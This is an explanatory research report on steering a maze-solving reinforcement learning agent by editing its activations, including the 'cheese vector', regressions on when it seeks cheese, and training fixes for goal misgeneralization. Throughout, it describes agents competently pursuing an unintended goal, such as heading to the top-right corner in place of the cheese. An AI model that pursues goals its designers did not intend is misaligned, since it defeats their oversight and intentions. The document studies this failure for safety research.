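# Steering the goals of maze-solving reinforcement learning agents with activation vectors

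## The maze task, the trained network and how its activations are read

In 2023, researchers studied a small neural network that had learned to steer a mouse to cheese in computer-generated mazes. They sent the mouse elsewhere without retraining the network, by overwriting one of the 32,768 numbers it computes at one layer. The network takes a picture of the maze as input and outputs a move.

Such numbers, called activations, exist only while the network processes one picture, whereas the weights are set by training and stay the same from one picture to the next. Developers normally change an agent's behaviour by training it further, which alters the weights. Editing activations leaves the weights unchanged and also tests what the activations do. If changing a number changes where the mouse goes, later layers must be using that number. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy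 Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside the network as well as in its behaviour. Their motive was safety, since a model can look well behaved in tests and still competently pursue something unintended once in use.

The project came out of SERI MATS, a mentorship programme for AI alignment research, where Alex Turner supervised Ulisse Mini and Peli Grietzer. Before releasing any results, Turner posted a questionnaire under the name TurnTrout, in *Predictions for shard theory mechanistic interpretability results*. Shard theory is the hypothesis that a trained agent's decisions come from many learned influences, each active in some contexts and not in others. Turner asked readers to assign probabilities to what the team might find, and committed the team to publishing whether or not the results were impressive. One respondent gave a 75% probability that it would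 be impossible to use hand edits to send the agent to a range of chosen squares in three quarters of random mazes.

Three posts followed in 2023. *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues, 11 March) reported the single-activation edit and a "cheese vector" that, when subtracted, made the agent mostly ignore the cheese. *Maze-solving agents* (Turner, 31 March) added a vector that draws the agent to the top-right corner. The third post, on 20 April, analysed the statistics of when the agent picks the cheese. The paper by Mini and colleagues, which has the same title as the 11 March post, came out in October with more measurements and two new co-authors, Mrinank Sharma and Austin Meek.

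### The mazes

Maze is one of sixteen games in Procgen, a benchmark for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn more reward. Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues built Procgen at OpenAI to test whether agents learn a skill or memorize particular levels (*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, 2019). A program generates every level, so the supply is practically endless. Agents overfitted badly to small sets of levels, and in some games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels to perform as well on unseen levels as on the ones they had trained on.

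In Maze, the player is a mouse that can move up, down, left or right, and each maze contains one piece of cheese. Mazes range from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. Each is centred on a 25 by 25 grid and wall fills the rest, so the smallest has eleven squares of wall on each side. The mouse starts in the bottom-left corner of the maze. The network receives a 64 by 64 pixel colour image of the entire grid, so each square is about two and a half pixels wide and the cheese is visible from the first step.

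The generator uses Kruskal's algorithm, which opens passages between separate regions until the whole maze is connected, without creating any loops. There is therefore exactly one shortest path between any two squares. At any junction, each exit leads to a different part of the maze, so an observer can tell from a single step which destination the mouse has moved towards.

### Training, and the goal that came out of it

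The 2023 team studied an agent that Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) had trained for *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Langosco et al. changed only the position of the cheese, which can be anywhere in the original game. They fixed it in the top-right corner during training and scattered it only at test time. The resulting agent ran past the cheese to the corner.

They called this goal misgeneralization, which means competently pursuing, in new situations, a goal other than the one the designers meant to instil. The mouse still navigated mazes well, but it went to the wrong place. The reward was not at fault, since the mouse earned it only by reaching the cheese. During training, however, going to the cheese and going to the top right had earned the same reward, so nothing in the data favoured the goal the designers intended.

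To separate this from plain incompetence, Langosco and colleagues compare two explanations of a path $\tau$ that a policy takes. The policy might be an agent pursuing some reward function $R$, or it might be a "device" $d$, a fixed rule from observations to actions with no aim behind it. Averaging over the candidates of each kind, with prior weights $\eta$, gives

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)=\sum_R p_{\text{agt}}(\tau\mid R)\,\eta_{\text{agt}}(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)=\sum_d p_{\text{dev}}(\tau\mid d)\,\eta_{\text{dev}}(d).$$

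A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment while $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ holds on average over its paths. The calculation worked as intended in a simple gridworld, where paths that kept heading for a goal's old position got a probability of 0.9999 of coming from an agent, compared with 0.07 for paths that wandered at random unless they happened on the old route. The sums quickly become intractable in larger environments, so for the mazes the evidence of goal misgeneralization is where the mouse goes.

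How much an agent's learned goal differs from the intended one depends on how varied its training was. Mini and colleagues describe fifteen networks from the original project, numbered by $n$ from 1 to 15, where network $n$ trained with the cheese on a random free square in the top-right $n$ by $n$ region. Each trained on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, which took about 30 hours on one graphics processor. The training algorithm was proximal policy optimization (PPO), which makes an action more likely when it turns out better than predicted and limits how much one update can change the policy. Reaching the cheese gave a reward of +10 and ended the episode. As the region widened, the agents did better on mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but location still influenced them until the region was quite large. Turner found that the $n=1$ agent never goes out of its way for cheese.

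Nearly all the experiments use the $n=5$ network, whose historical goal region is the top-right 5 by 5 squares. A mouse that simply went to the corner square would often have missed cheese a few squares away, so this network had to learn something about both cheese and the top right. By the end of training it reached the cheese reliably. When the cheese can be anywhere in the maze, the network goes to the cheese in some mazes, to the corner in others, and occasionally to neither. In mazes where the cheese and the corner lie on different paths, it still reached the cheese about 71% of the time. "Misgeneralized" is therefore a fair description of its behavior in particular mazes but too strong for the agent as a whole, which is a large part of why its internals are worth studying.

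Changing how an agent is trained can reduce goal misgeneralization. In CoinRun, another Procgen game, Langosco and colleagues got much better results by placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) examines a different training objective, minimizing the worst expected regret. Regret is the gap between the reward a policy gets on a level and the best reward available there. Maximizing average reward can leave a large gap on rare levels, which minimizing the worst expected regret prevents. The paper proves that goal misgeneralization remains possible when training approximately maximizes average reward, but not when it approximately minimizes the worst expected regret. In grid-world experiments, existing regret-based methods resisted the problem better, though they did not always find the policy the theory describes.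 The maze team instead studied a network whose goal had already misgeneralized.

### From picture to move

The maze agent is a policy network, which takes an observation and outputs a probability for each possible action. Its design comes from *IMPALA* (Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues, 2018), which introduced a DeepMind system for training one agent on many tasks at once. The larger of the paper's two networks had 15 convolutional layers, 1.6 million parameters and a recurrent component that carried information from one time step to the next. Langosco and colleagues kept the convolutional design but removed the recurrent component, so each move depends only on the current picture. Their version has 3.5 million parameters.

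A forward pass is one run of the network from picture to move, and it consists mostly of convolutions. A convolutional layer slides a small window of weights across its input and computes a number at every position. The resulting grid of numbers is called a channel. A layer has many channels, each with its own weights, so each can respond to a different feature of the picture. Because a channel uses the same weights at every position, one that responds to cheese on the left of the image can respond in much the same way to cheese on the right.

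The fifteen convolutions fall into three IMPALA blocks of five. Each block works like this:

1. A convolution produces a new set of channels.
2. Max pooling keeps the largest value in each small neighbourhood and halves the height and width of the grid.
3. Two residual blocks follow. Each applies two convolutions, with a step before each that sets negative values to zero (a ReLU), and then adds the result to what came in, so that an input $x$ leaves as $x + F(x)$.

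The grids shrink from 64 by 64 in the image to 32 by 32, 16 by 16 and finally 8 by 8. After the third block, the network flattens the grids into one list, passes it through a fully connected layer, and splits into two heads. The value head estimates future reward and matters only for training. The policy head produces the action probabilities. It has 15 outputs because all Procgen games share one set of controls. In Maze, these outputs map to five actions: the four moves and doing nothing. Seven of the 15 correspond to doing nothing.

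The edits take place about halfway through, at the first residual addition of the second block. At that point there are 128 channels of 16 by 16, hence

$$128 \times 16 \times 16 = 32{,}768$$

activations. The choice of layer was empirical. By Turner's account the team subtracted the cheese vector at every available layer and kept the one where the effect seemed interesting. Results from this layer therefore show what an edit can do at a favourable spot, and say little about how an arbitrary layer would respond.

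The layer still has the spatial layout of the image, which makes its activations readable: the top-left cell of each channel corresponds to the top left of the image. Each channel's 16 by 16 grid covers 25 by 25 maze squares, so a cell spans about 1.6 squares in each direction and doesn't match a single square. Mini and colleagues scale the grid linearly onto the maze to mark the location an edit points to. Each convolution moves information only a short distance, and nothing directly connects distant parts of the image until the fully connected layer at the end. Activations halfway through the network therefore mostly reflect what is in the corresponding region of the maze.

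### Changing an activation

To make an activation edit, the experimenter runs the forward pass up to a chosen layer, replaces that layer's activations $h$ with altered ones $h'$, and lets the remaining layers compute the action probabilities from $h'$. The network has no memory between steps, so the experimenter has to repeat the edit at every step for as long as the effect should last.

The simplest alteration is to clamp one activation: pick a channel and a cell and fix the value there. The edit from the opening of this section sets one cell of channel 55 to +5.5. Another is to add a whole grid of numbers at once,

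$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $v$ has the same 128 × 16 × 16 shape as $h$ and $\alpha$ sets its strength and sign. The experimenter gets $v$ by running the network on two pictures that differ in one respect, such as whether the cheese is there, and subtracting one set of activations from the other. This is a steering vector. It takes no optimization, only two forward passes and a subtraction. A further option, resampling, is to copy selected channels from a forward pass on a different maze, which tests what information those channels carry.

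### Seeing the whole policy at once

Watching the mouse run is a poor way to judge an edit. The agent draws its moves at random from the probabilities, so two runs through one maze can differ, and each run visits only some of the squares. Mini proposed drawing the policy as a field of arrows. The experimenter places the mouse on each open square in turn, runs a forward pass, and draws an arrow with components

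$$x = P(\text{right}) - P(\text{left}), \qquad y = P(\text{up}) - P(\text{down}).$$

If the network assigns probability 0.6 to right, 0.2 to left, 0.1 to up and 0.05 each to down and doing nothing, the arrow is (0.4, 0.05), which points mostly right and very slightly up. Drawing these arrows across the maze shows where the mouse would tend to go from each position. Subtracting the unedited network's arrows from the edited network's shows what the edit changed and where.

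An arrow discards information, because the five action probabilities have four degrees of freedom and an arrow has only two. A missing arrow can mean that the mouse will almost certainly stay put, or that left and right are equally likely. The selection of mazes is a bigger concern. Turner, Grietzer, Mini and colleagues chose the mazes in their first gallery because they were interesting and easy to read, and they acknowledge that this gives a slanted view, since the agent reaches the cheese in many test mazes. The arrow plots are useful for forming hypotheses, but measuring how often a behavior occurs requires counting over mazes that were not hand-picked.

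Most of that counting happens at decision squares. TurnTrout defined a decision square in the questionnaire as the place where the path from the bottom left splits, with one branch leading to the cheese and the other to the top right corner. Some mazes have none because the cheese lies on the way to the corner, so a successful run can't show whether the cheese or the corner drew the mouse. For their statistics, Mini and colleagues sampled 10,000 mazes and removed those without a decision square and those whose cheese lay in the historical goal region, which left 5,239. Researchers can compare the probabilities the network assigns to moves at each maze's decision square before and after an edit, without running the mouse.

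## When the agent goes to the cheese and when it goes to the corner

After watching videos of the agent, Turner and Grietzer had the impression that it went for the cheese when the cheese was near the agent or near the top-right corner. To check, they used 5,239 mazes with a decision square, each of which the agent had run once, and looked for features of a maze that predicted whether the run ended at the cheese. Always guessing "cheese" would be right in 71.4% of these mazes, so a useful prediction has to beat that.

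### Three distances that predict the outcome

They started with eleven measurements. Ten of these were distances, either in a straight line or in steps along the maze's path, between five pairs of landmarks: the cheese and the decision square, and each of those with the top-right square and with the top-right 5 by 5 region. The eleventh was the distance of the cheese from the bottom-left corner of the grid. Logistic regression turns a weighted sum of such measurements into a probability:

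$$P(\text{cheese})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1x_1+b_2x_2+\dots)}}$$

A negative coefficient $b_i$ means the agent reaches the cheese less often as $x_i$ grows, if the other measurements stay the same. The researchers fitted the coefficients on 80% of the mazes, tested the predictions on the other 20%, and averaged the results over many random splits.

Six of the eleven measurements beat the baseline when used alone, and all six were distances from the cheese to something else. The best was the straight-line distance from the cheese to the 5 by 5 region, at 77.5%. No measure of the distance from the decision square to the corner beat the baseline alone.

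The main model uses three distances and gets 82.4% of the held-out mazes right. Its intercept $b_0$ is 1.355.

| Distance | Coefficient | Accuracy if dropped |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese to top-right square, straight line | −1.405 | 75.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, steps | −0.577 | 81.9% |
| Decision square to cheese, straight line | −0.516 | 81.7% |

The first coefficient means that the agent is less likely to reach cheese that is farther from the corner, even when the cheese is equally close to the decision square. The second means that the agent is less likely to reach cheese that requires a longer walk. The third means that it is also less likely to reach cheese that is farther away in a straight line, even if the walk is no longer.

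One more unit of the first distance, on whatever scale the regression used, multiplies the odds of reaching the cheese by $e^{-1.405}$, or about 0.25. The coefficients are not per maze square, because the cheese in these mazes is always at least five squares from the corner, and −1.405 per square would make the regression predict failure everywhere. Peli and Alex put little weight on the coefficients' magnitudes and more on their signs.

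Raising accuracy from 71.4% to 82.4% removes a bit more than a third of the errors. Some of the remaining errors are probably unavoidable, because the agent samples its moves and can miss the cheese by chance. The regression is good evidence that the choice depends on the layout of the maze, but weaker evidence about which features of the layout matter, since many of them are correlated.

### The problem of correlated distances

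Dan Braun raised this problem in a comment on the March post, which had reported an earlier version of the regression. When two predictors are strongly correlated, which statisticians call multicollinearity, it is hard to separate their effects with a regression. The regression can give one predictor too much weight and compensate with the other, and Braun warned that "even the sign may be misleading."

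The worry applied here. Cheese that is many steps from the decision square is usually also far away in a straight line, and the correlation between the two distances is 0.886. A standard measure of the damage is the variance inflation factor,

$$\text{VIF}_i=\frac{1}{1-R_i^2},$$

where $R_i^2$ is the share of the variation in predictor $i$ that the other predictors account for. Values above 4 are a warning sign. In the three-distance model, both distances from the decision square to the cheese come out at about 4.65, so their coefficients are roughly twice as uncertain as they would be without the overlap. The distance from the cheese to the corner has a VIF of only 1.05. With all six successful predictors in one model, Mini and colleagues found values as high as 108, because the distances to the corner square and to the corner region are nearly the same thing.

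The researchers looked for coefficients that kept their sign when the data and the set of predictors changed. They fitted the six-predictor model on 2,000 random splits, and only the three distances in the table kept the negative sign they had individually. (The paper prints one of the three as +0.523 where the post has −0.523. Only the minus sign fits what both report about stability.) They then fitted models on 200 random subsets of the predictors. The two distances from the decision square to the cheese never changed sign. The distance from the cheese to the corner changed sign a few times according to the post, but never according to the paper. A second batch of 10,000 runs gave the same pattern of signs.

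The stable sign is decent evidence against a pure artifact, but it doesn't rigorously establish cause, and Peli and Alex call their own procedure non-rigorous. The most convincing support for the effect of steps comes from mazes they edited by hand. Lengthening the path to the cheese while keeping the straight-line distances fixed reliably made the agent less likely to turn towards the cheese. They measured the probability of the first move at the decision square, so the result can't be explained by a partly random agent having more chances to go wrong on a longer path.

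There is much weaker evidence that the straight-line distance from the decision square to the cheese matters. Dropping it lowers accuracy by 0.7 percentage points in the first batch of runs and not at all in the second. Mazes that vary only this distance are hard to build, and the few hand edits gave mixed results. Mini and colleagues also ran the three-distance regression on thirteen of the networks from the original project, with about 550 mazes for each. The coefficients for the other two distances were negative in all thirteen networks, while the coefficient for this one was negative in nine, zero in three and positive in one. The body of the paper nevertheless describes the agent's pursuit of cheese as "perceptually activated" by visual proximity, a stronger claim than its appendix supports.

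There is also a loose end. Adding the number of steps from the cheese to the top-right square raises accuracy from 82.4% to 84.1%, but its coefficient is positive, whereas on its own it was negative. Peli and Alex decline to interpret it, since other fourth predictors give similar gains that don't add up when combined. The geometry of the mazes suggests an interpretation, though. There are no loops, so the path from the cheese to the corner always passes through the decision square:

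$$d(\text{cheese},\text{corner})=d(\text{cheese},\text{decision square})+d(\text{decision square},\text{corner}).$$

The first term on the right is already in the model, so the second term, the length of the path from the decision square to the corner, is the only new information. A positive coefficient would then mean that the agent takes the cheese more often when the corner is further away, which would be unsurprising if the cheese and the corner are competing goals. This effect might not show up in the one-at-a-time regressions because when the decision square is far from the corner, the cheese tends to be far from it too, and the two effects could cancel. None of the published checks tests this directly.

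### Shards or a utility function

The difference between steps and straight lines matters for what kind of goal the agent has. Suppose it puts a fixed value $C$ on the cheese and $K$ on the corner, and discounts rewards by a factor $\gamma<1$ for each step of delay. At a decision square $k$ steps from the cheese and $m$ steps from the corner, it should choose the cheese when

$$\gamma^{k}C>\gamma^{m}K.$$

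This condition depends only on numbers of steps, so the agent should make the same choice in any two mazes with the same $k$ and $m$, wherever the cheese is in the picture.

A fixed value for each target plus discounting looks like a poor description of this network. The straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner doesn't appear in the condition, yet it is the strongest predictor. Its coefficient is still strongly negative, at −2.181, in the four-predictor model, which in effect contains both $k$ and $m$. An effect of the straight-line distance between the decision square and the cheese would violate the condition most directly, but the argument doesn't depend on one.

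Peli and Alex prefer to describe the agent in terms of shards. In training, when the mouse clearly moved towards the cheese, the cheese was nearly always close to both the mouse and the top right corner. They suggest that the network learned separate influences towards the cheese and towards the corner, and that each becomes stronger the more the current maze resembles the situations in which it used to earn reward. The agent usually goes for cheese that is nearby and close to the corner, which resembles training in both respects. On this account, distant cheese in the bottom right attracts the agent less because it resembles training in neither respect.

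This account explains why both kinds of closeness should matter, and why their effects should be gradual. The regression can't confirm that the effects are gradual, because a logistic curve is always smooth and would hide a threshold if there were one. The account is also flexible, since it doesn't predict the size of any effect, and "resembles training" could describe many measurements besides the three that worked.

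They concede that a fairly simple utility function might do as well. Imagine an agent that gets some value on every turn, more of it the closer it is to the top right, and a constant extra amount while it shares a square with the cheese. It discounts the future, and it doesn't know that reaching the cheese ends the episode. For such an agent, the value of being on square $s$ is

$$u(s)=f\big(d(s,\text{corner})\big)+c\cdot\mathbf{1}[s=\text{cheese}],$$

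with $f$ falling as the distance grows. Cheese near the corner is then attractive because the agent can sit on it and still collect most of the value of being near the corner. Cheese many steps away is less attractive because the payoff comes later. Those are the two well-supported effects. Peli and Alex doubt that a model like this would survive a proper numerical test, but they don't report one.

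Checking whether the agent's priorities change as it walks could separate the two descriptions. If it favoured the corner from one square and the cheese from the next, with nothing else different, no fixed ranking of the two would describe it. The researchers weakly suspect that this happens. The regressions can't show it because they use only one decision square per maze, but the arrow plots could because they cover every square.

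On current evidence, whether the agent goes to the cheese or the corner depends on context in a way that the simplest utility function doesn't capture. The shard description summarizes this reasonably well, but it hasn't yet predicted the agent's behavior better than a more carefully constructed utility function. One commenter on the post expected stronger agents to look less shard-like.

### Goals left over from earlier training

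The shard description links an agent's choices to what earned reward during training. Testing that link properly requires varying the training, which the 2023 team mostly did not do. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) varied it across 108 agents. These were convolutional networks with 4.8 million parameters that learned to reach a coloured shape, such as a red cross, in 8 by 8 mazes. Twelve trained on a single object, and the other 96 started as copies of those twelve and then trained on a second object.

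Each agent then faced pairs of objects, 276 pairs in all, some with a colour or shape it had never trained on. Brown and Young ran 100 episodes per pair and counted which object the agent reached first. Nothing in training had rewarded any particular choice between two objects, so the choices could have been a mess. To find out, they gave each object one score per agent, in the manner of chess ratings:

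$$P(A\text{ over }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_A-s_B)}}.$$

Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted which object the agent would favour in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. This figure excludes near-ties and is an average over a larger set of almost 300 agents, including some trained with a distracting second object in the maze.

These scores fit the utility description, since one number per object is about as simple as a utility function gets, but an agent that went to the nearer object, with a slight bias towards crosses, could also have a tidy set of scores. The objects and the agent started in random places, so averaging over 100 episodes removes most of the influence of distance. The finding is therefore compatible with the regressions on the cheese agent, which measure how the choice varies from one maze to the next.

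The results on training history are more directly relevant to shards. An agent that trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds. Overall, two-stage agents still valued features found only in their first goal much more than comparable agents that had never trained on those features. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For instance, training on a red cross after a red diamond mostly made the agent like red. Reversing the order of two such goals could change the agent's final preferences considerably.

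Brown and Young have a small model that reproduces much of this. It describes an object by a list of features $\phi$, and gives it the value $\phi\cdot Sw$. Here $w$ is a list of ten numbers that training changes, and $S$ is a fixed matrix for how readily each feature gains value and how much features get confused with one another. Training to convergence on a goal with features $\phi_g$ takes the numbers from $w_0$ to

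$$w=w_0+\left(\frac{1/\tau-\phi_g\cdot Sw_0}{\lVert S^{T}\phi_g\rVert^2}\right)S^{T}\phi_g,$$

where $1/\tau$ is the value the goal has when training stops. The numerator is how far the goal's value still has to rise. If the first stage has already made red valuable, a red cross has less far to go, so the cross shape picks up little value of its own. Training also moves $w$ in one direction only, and whatever lies at right angles to that direction stays as it was. Hence old goals persist.

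With 57 parameters fitted across all the agents, the model correctly predicts which object an agent prefers in 87.71% of pairs. A version that uses only the last stage of training is right for 77.28%, so earlier training matters. A version that uses both goals but ignores their order is right for 87.10%, so order matters much less overall than the striking individual cases suggest. Each agent was trained with only one random seed, and all of them shared one architecture and one kind of task.

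### Changing which mazes the agent trains on

If the agent's tendency to go to the corner comes from its training mazes, adding mazes where the cheese can be anywhere should weaken it. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* uses a task called "cheese in the corner" to measure how many such mazes are needed. The agent, a mouse, moves on a 13 by 13 grid in which each square is a wall with probability 25%. The cheese is in the top-left corner in most training levels and can be anywhere in a chosen share $\alpha$ of them.

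When $\alpha$ is small, training can produce an agent that seeks the corner instead of the cheese. Suppose returns range from 0 to 1. An agent that always takes the best route to the corner does perfectly when the cheese is there and loses at most 1 on each of the other levels, which make up a fraction $\alpha$ of the total. Its average return is therefore within $\alpha$ of the best possible. If training only gets within some tolerance $\varepsilon$ of the best average, and $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, this agent is good enough. Regret-based training addresses the problem with an adversary that looks for the levels where the agent's regret is highest, which for a corner-seeker are the levels with the cheese somewhere else.

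Ordinary training on randomly drawn levels produced agents that went to the corner instead of the cheese until about 10% of the levels had the cheese outside the corner. These agents could navigate the mazes, since they collected high returns when the experimenters scored them on reaching the corner. All the regret-based methods produced agents that went to the cheese when only 1% of levels had it outside the corner. The strongest method did so at every positive share tested, down to 0.001%, or one level in 100,000.

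The strongest method, however, edited copies of the levels where the agent did worst and used a shortest-path algorithm to compute the exact best return for each level. Designers of a more realistic task would rarely know that number. They could instead use the best return the agent has achieved on the level, but methods that relied on this estimate failed at larger values of $\alpha$. When there were no exceptional levels at all, the adversary had none to find unless its edits could move the cheese.

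Another test resembles the regressions on the 2023 agent but is more tightly controlled, because the experimenters fixed the walls and the mouse's starting square and moved only the cheese, through 122 positions. As $\alpha$ rose or the training method improved, the agent did well with the cheese in more of these positions, though some agents still failed at some positions. In another variation, the cheese in the exceptional levels stayed within a small region around the corner, which is closer to how the 2023 agent was trained. Ordinary training did badly for every size of region, while the regret-based methods sometimes still produced agents that found cheese anywhere in the maze. All of these methods need a simulator that can generate the exceptional levels and a reward that is correct in them.

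## Subtracting the cheese vector

The regressions predict which mazes send the agent to the cheese, but they don't explain how a few yellow pixels lead the agent to move toward them. To remove the influence of those pixels inside the network, the 2023 team measured what the cheese adds to the activations halfway through the network and subtracted that amount at every step. The agent then mostly ignored the cheese and headed for the top right.

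Subtracting the cheese vector was the first edit Mini and colleagues tried, on the first network they looked at, and they took its easy success as a hopeful sign. But in January 2023, Turner looked for similar vectors for things other than cheese and found none.

### Computing the vector

The cheese vector is a steering vector computed from two pictures of the same maze, one with the cheese and one without. The mouse is on its starting square in both.

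Write $A(m,c,x)$ for the 32,768 activations at the edited layer when the maze has walls $m$, the cheese is at $c$ and the mouse is at $x$. Let $s$ be the starting square, and let $\varnothing$ stand for "no cheese". Then the cheese vector is

$$v = A(m,c,s) - A(m,\varnothing,s),$$

and at every step of the run the experimenter adds $\alpha v$ to the activations, with $\alpha=-1$ to subtract the vector and $\alpha=+1$ to add it. The vector stays the same for the whole run while the mouse moves about. As Mini and colleagues point out, this amounts to giving the layer a custom bias term, a constant that it adds whatever the input.

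They illustrate the arithmetic with an imaginary network that has only two activations at this layer. With cheese in the picture the activations are (1, 3), and without it they are (0, 2), so the cheese vector is

$$(1,3)-(0,2)=(1,1).$$

Later, the mouse is in the top-right corner, the cheese is still visible, and the activations are (0, 0). Subtracting the vector gives (−1, −1), and the remaining layers compute the move from those two numbers.

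### How this differs from deleting the cheese

The result looks trivial at first because the cheese vector is the activations with cheese minus the activations without it, so subtracting it from the activations with cheese should leave the activations without. This holds on the starting square, where (1, 3) minus (1, 1) is (0, 2), which is what the imaginary network computes when there is no cheese.

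The cancellation is exact only there, because that is where the mouse stood when the experimenter computed the vector. Let $\Delta(x)=A(m,c,x)-A(m,\varnothing,x)$ be what the cheese adds when the mouse is at $x$. The cheese vector is $\Delta(s)$, so subtracting it at some other square gives

$$A(m,c,x)-\Delta(s)=A(m,\varnothing,x)+\big[\Delta(x)-\Delta(s)\big].$$

The edited activations equal those of a cheese-free maze plus an error, the bracket on the right. Suppose in the top-right corner the imaginary network would have produced (−1, −0.5) without cheese. The edit produces (−1, −1), so the first activation is correct and the second is 0.5 too low.

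In the real network, subtracting the vector should come close to deleting the cheese in large mazes, and differ from it mainly when the mouse or the starting square is close to the cheese. Convolutions carry information only a limited distance, so the mouse's position can change what the cheese adds only at activations that depend on both. If the mouse and the starting square are both far enough from the cheese, the error is exactly zero. The distance required is considerable, because eight convolutions and two rounds of pooling come before the edited layer, but the influence probably becomes faint well before it vanishes.

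This partly explains why the network still behaved coherently, which surprised Mini and colleagues because the network had not been trained with added bias terms. With $\alpha=-1$, the later layers receive activations close to those for an ordinary maze without cheese, and the network navigates sensibly in such mazes.

A commenter on the March post by Mini and colleagues extended this idea to the input pixels, where subtracting the vector would simply erase the cheese from the picture. The commenter expected subtraction to work at any layer where the network is still decoding the image, and to fail once it starts planning moves. The first prediction must hold for the earliest layers, because the cancellation there is exact or nearly so. But Turner recalled, without rechecking, that the vector didn't really work anywhere except at the chosen layer. It is hard to see how both can be true. A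 layer-by-layer comparison would be useful, and might also locate the point where the commenter thinks planning begins.

### Decisions in 100 mazes

The maze generator builds each maze from a number called a seed. Mini and colleagues measured the probability that the network gave to moving towards the cheese at the decision square in 100 mazes, seeds 0 to 99. Subtracting the cheese vector lowered the median probability from 0.81 to 0.03. Most of the lost probability went to the move towards the corner, while the chance of doing anything else, such as standing still or turning back, hardly changed. The subtraction noticeably raised the probability of going to the cheese in only one maze, seed 16, where it rose by 0.005.

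This is a large effect, and the mazes were the first hundred, so nobody had picked them for their favorable results. The test covers a single move in each maze. That move is a good but imperfect guide to where the mouse ends up, because a mouse that takes the other branch can only reach the cheese by coming back.

The researchers also found that optimizing $\alpha$ made no appreciable difference. This may be partly because the next residual block begins by setting negative values to zero. Once the subtraction has pushed an activation below zero, subtracting more has no effect inside that block, although the negative value still passes around the block through the residual addition.

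Any disturbance of this size might put the agent off cheese. The control was to add a random vector instead, with entries of similar magnitude to those of the cheese vector. The policy stopped working, with short arrows pointing in all directions. The cheese vector therefore has a specific effect, since subtracting it changes where the agent goes without harming its ability to get there.

The control is weaker than it looks, because a cheese vector has to be zero wherever the cheese is out of reach of the convolutions, whereas random numbers, if they covered the whole layer, would also disturb activations for parts of the maze that have nothing to do with the cheese. A better comparison is a real cheese vector from the wrong maze, which has the right size and the right kind of structure. The team tried this for other reasons, subtracting the vector from seed 0 in seed 3, and the mouse navigated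 basically as before. Subtracting a vector of this kind evidently doesn't have to disrupt navigation, and whether it reduces cheese-seeking depends on which maze the vector came from.

Adding the vector with $\alpha=+1$ barely changed the probabilities at the decision squares. The team had first thought that they had found a general motivation to seek cheese, which subtracting the vector weakened. If so, adding the vector should have strengthened it. The median probability was already 0.81, which left little room for an increase, but that can't be the whole explanation. The unedited agent misses the cheese in more than a quarter of the mazes that have a decision square, and in those mazes there was plenty of room for a stronger motivation to have an effect.

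### The blinding hypothesis

Peli Grietzer proposed that the vector affects what the agent sees. Subtracting it would signal to the later layers that there is nothing at a certain place in the image, and adding it would signal strongly that there is cheese there. The added signal would be redundant when the agent already sees the cheese clearly, which would explain why addition has so little effect. On this reading, subtraction hides the cheese and may leave the agent's attraction to visible cheese unchanged.

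If the hypothesis is right, a cheese vector should also carry over from one maze to another when the cheese is in the same place in both, even if everything else is different. "Place" here means position in the image the network receives, including the wall that surrounds smaller mazes. Seeds 0 and 795 have different layouts and wall colours, but their cheese is at the same position on the left. Subtracting the seed 0 vector in seed 795 made the agent ignore the cheese. The failure in seed 3 also fits the hypothesis, since that maze is 5 by 5 and sits in the middle of the grid, far from the left-hand side.

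A vector often still worked when the cheese in the second maze was up to two squares away, horizontally and vertically, from its position in the first. This makes sense because a shift of two squares moves the cheese by little more than one cell at the layer's resolution.

This evidence is suggestive but limited. Mini and colleagues call their transfer results qualitative and don't report how many pairs of mazes they tried or how often the transfer worked. The agent was also already only weakly attracted to the cheese in seed 795, so there was little attraction to remove. Still, the transfer establishes fairly well that the vector depends mostly on where the cheese is and very little on where the walls are.

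The other prediction is more demanding. If subtraction hides the cheese, an edited network given a maze with cheese should behave like an unedited network given the same maze without it. The team drew the arrows for both conditions and subtracted one set from the other. In seeds 0 and 12, the differences were practically zero at every open square, even though cancellation is guaranteed at only one of them.

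In seed 7 and a few other mazes, the two sets of arrows differed, and Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese is an important but incomplete approximation of what the vector does. The March post first says that the subtraction does not produce a policy that acts as if it can't see the cheese, but later says that it often does basically that.

The error term from earlier may explain the exceptions. Seed 7 is a 5 by 5 maze, so the mouse is never more than four squares from the cheese in either direction, even at the start. The cheese's effect on the activations should therefore depend noticeably on where the mouse is, and a vector computed at the starting square will be somewhat wrong elsewhere. If this is the explanation, seed 7 shows only that a fixed vector is an imprecise way to blind the agent, and is not evidence against blinding as such. But small mazes can't always be a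 problem, because in seed 54, which is 7 by 7, subtraction made the agent basically ignore cheese it had been going for.

The idea would be easy to test by computing a fresh vector at every square, which would cancel the cheese exactly, and measuring how its difference from the fixed vector varies with the distance from mouse to cheese. Comparing the edited network with the cheese-free condition over the same 100 mazes would also be more informative than three hand-picked plots.

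### The other fourteen networks

A result from one network could be an accident of its training, so after the March post Turner tried the cheese vector on the other fourteen networks from the original project. He had avoided looking at their results so that he could test his predictions. Before running the tests, he gave an 80% probability that the technique would "visibly, obviously work" on at least seven of them. By "work" he meant that in mazes where the agent goes to the cheese, subtracting the vector would substantially reduce the number of arrows pointing to the cheese.

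The prediction turned out to be too cautious, since the technique worked on every network for which the question made sense:

| Training region | Effect of subtracting the cheese vector |
|---|---|
| 1 by 1 | Nothing to remove: the agent never goes out of its way for cheese |
| 2 by 2 | Somewhat ambiguous: the agent only rarely moves towards cheese |
| 3 by 3 to 13 by 13, and 15 by 15 | Works much as in the 5 by 5 network |
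| 14 by 14 | Works, but less cleanly |

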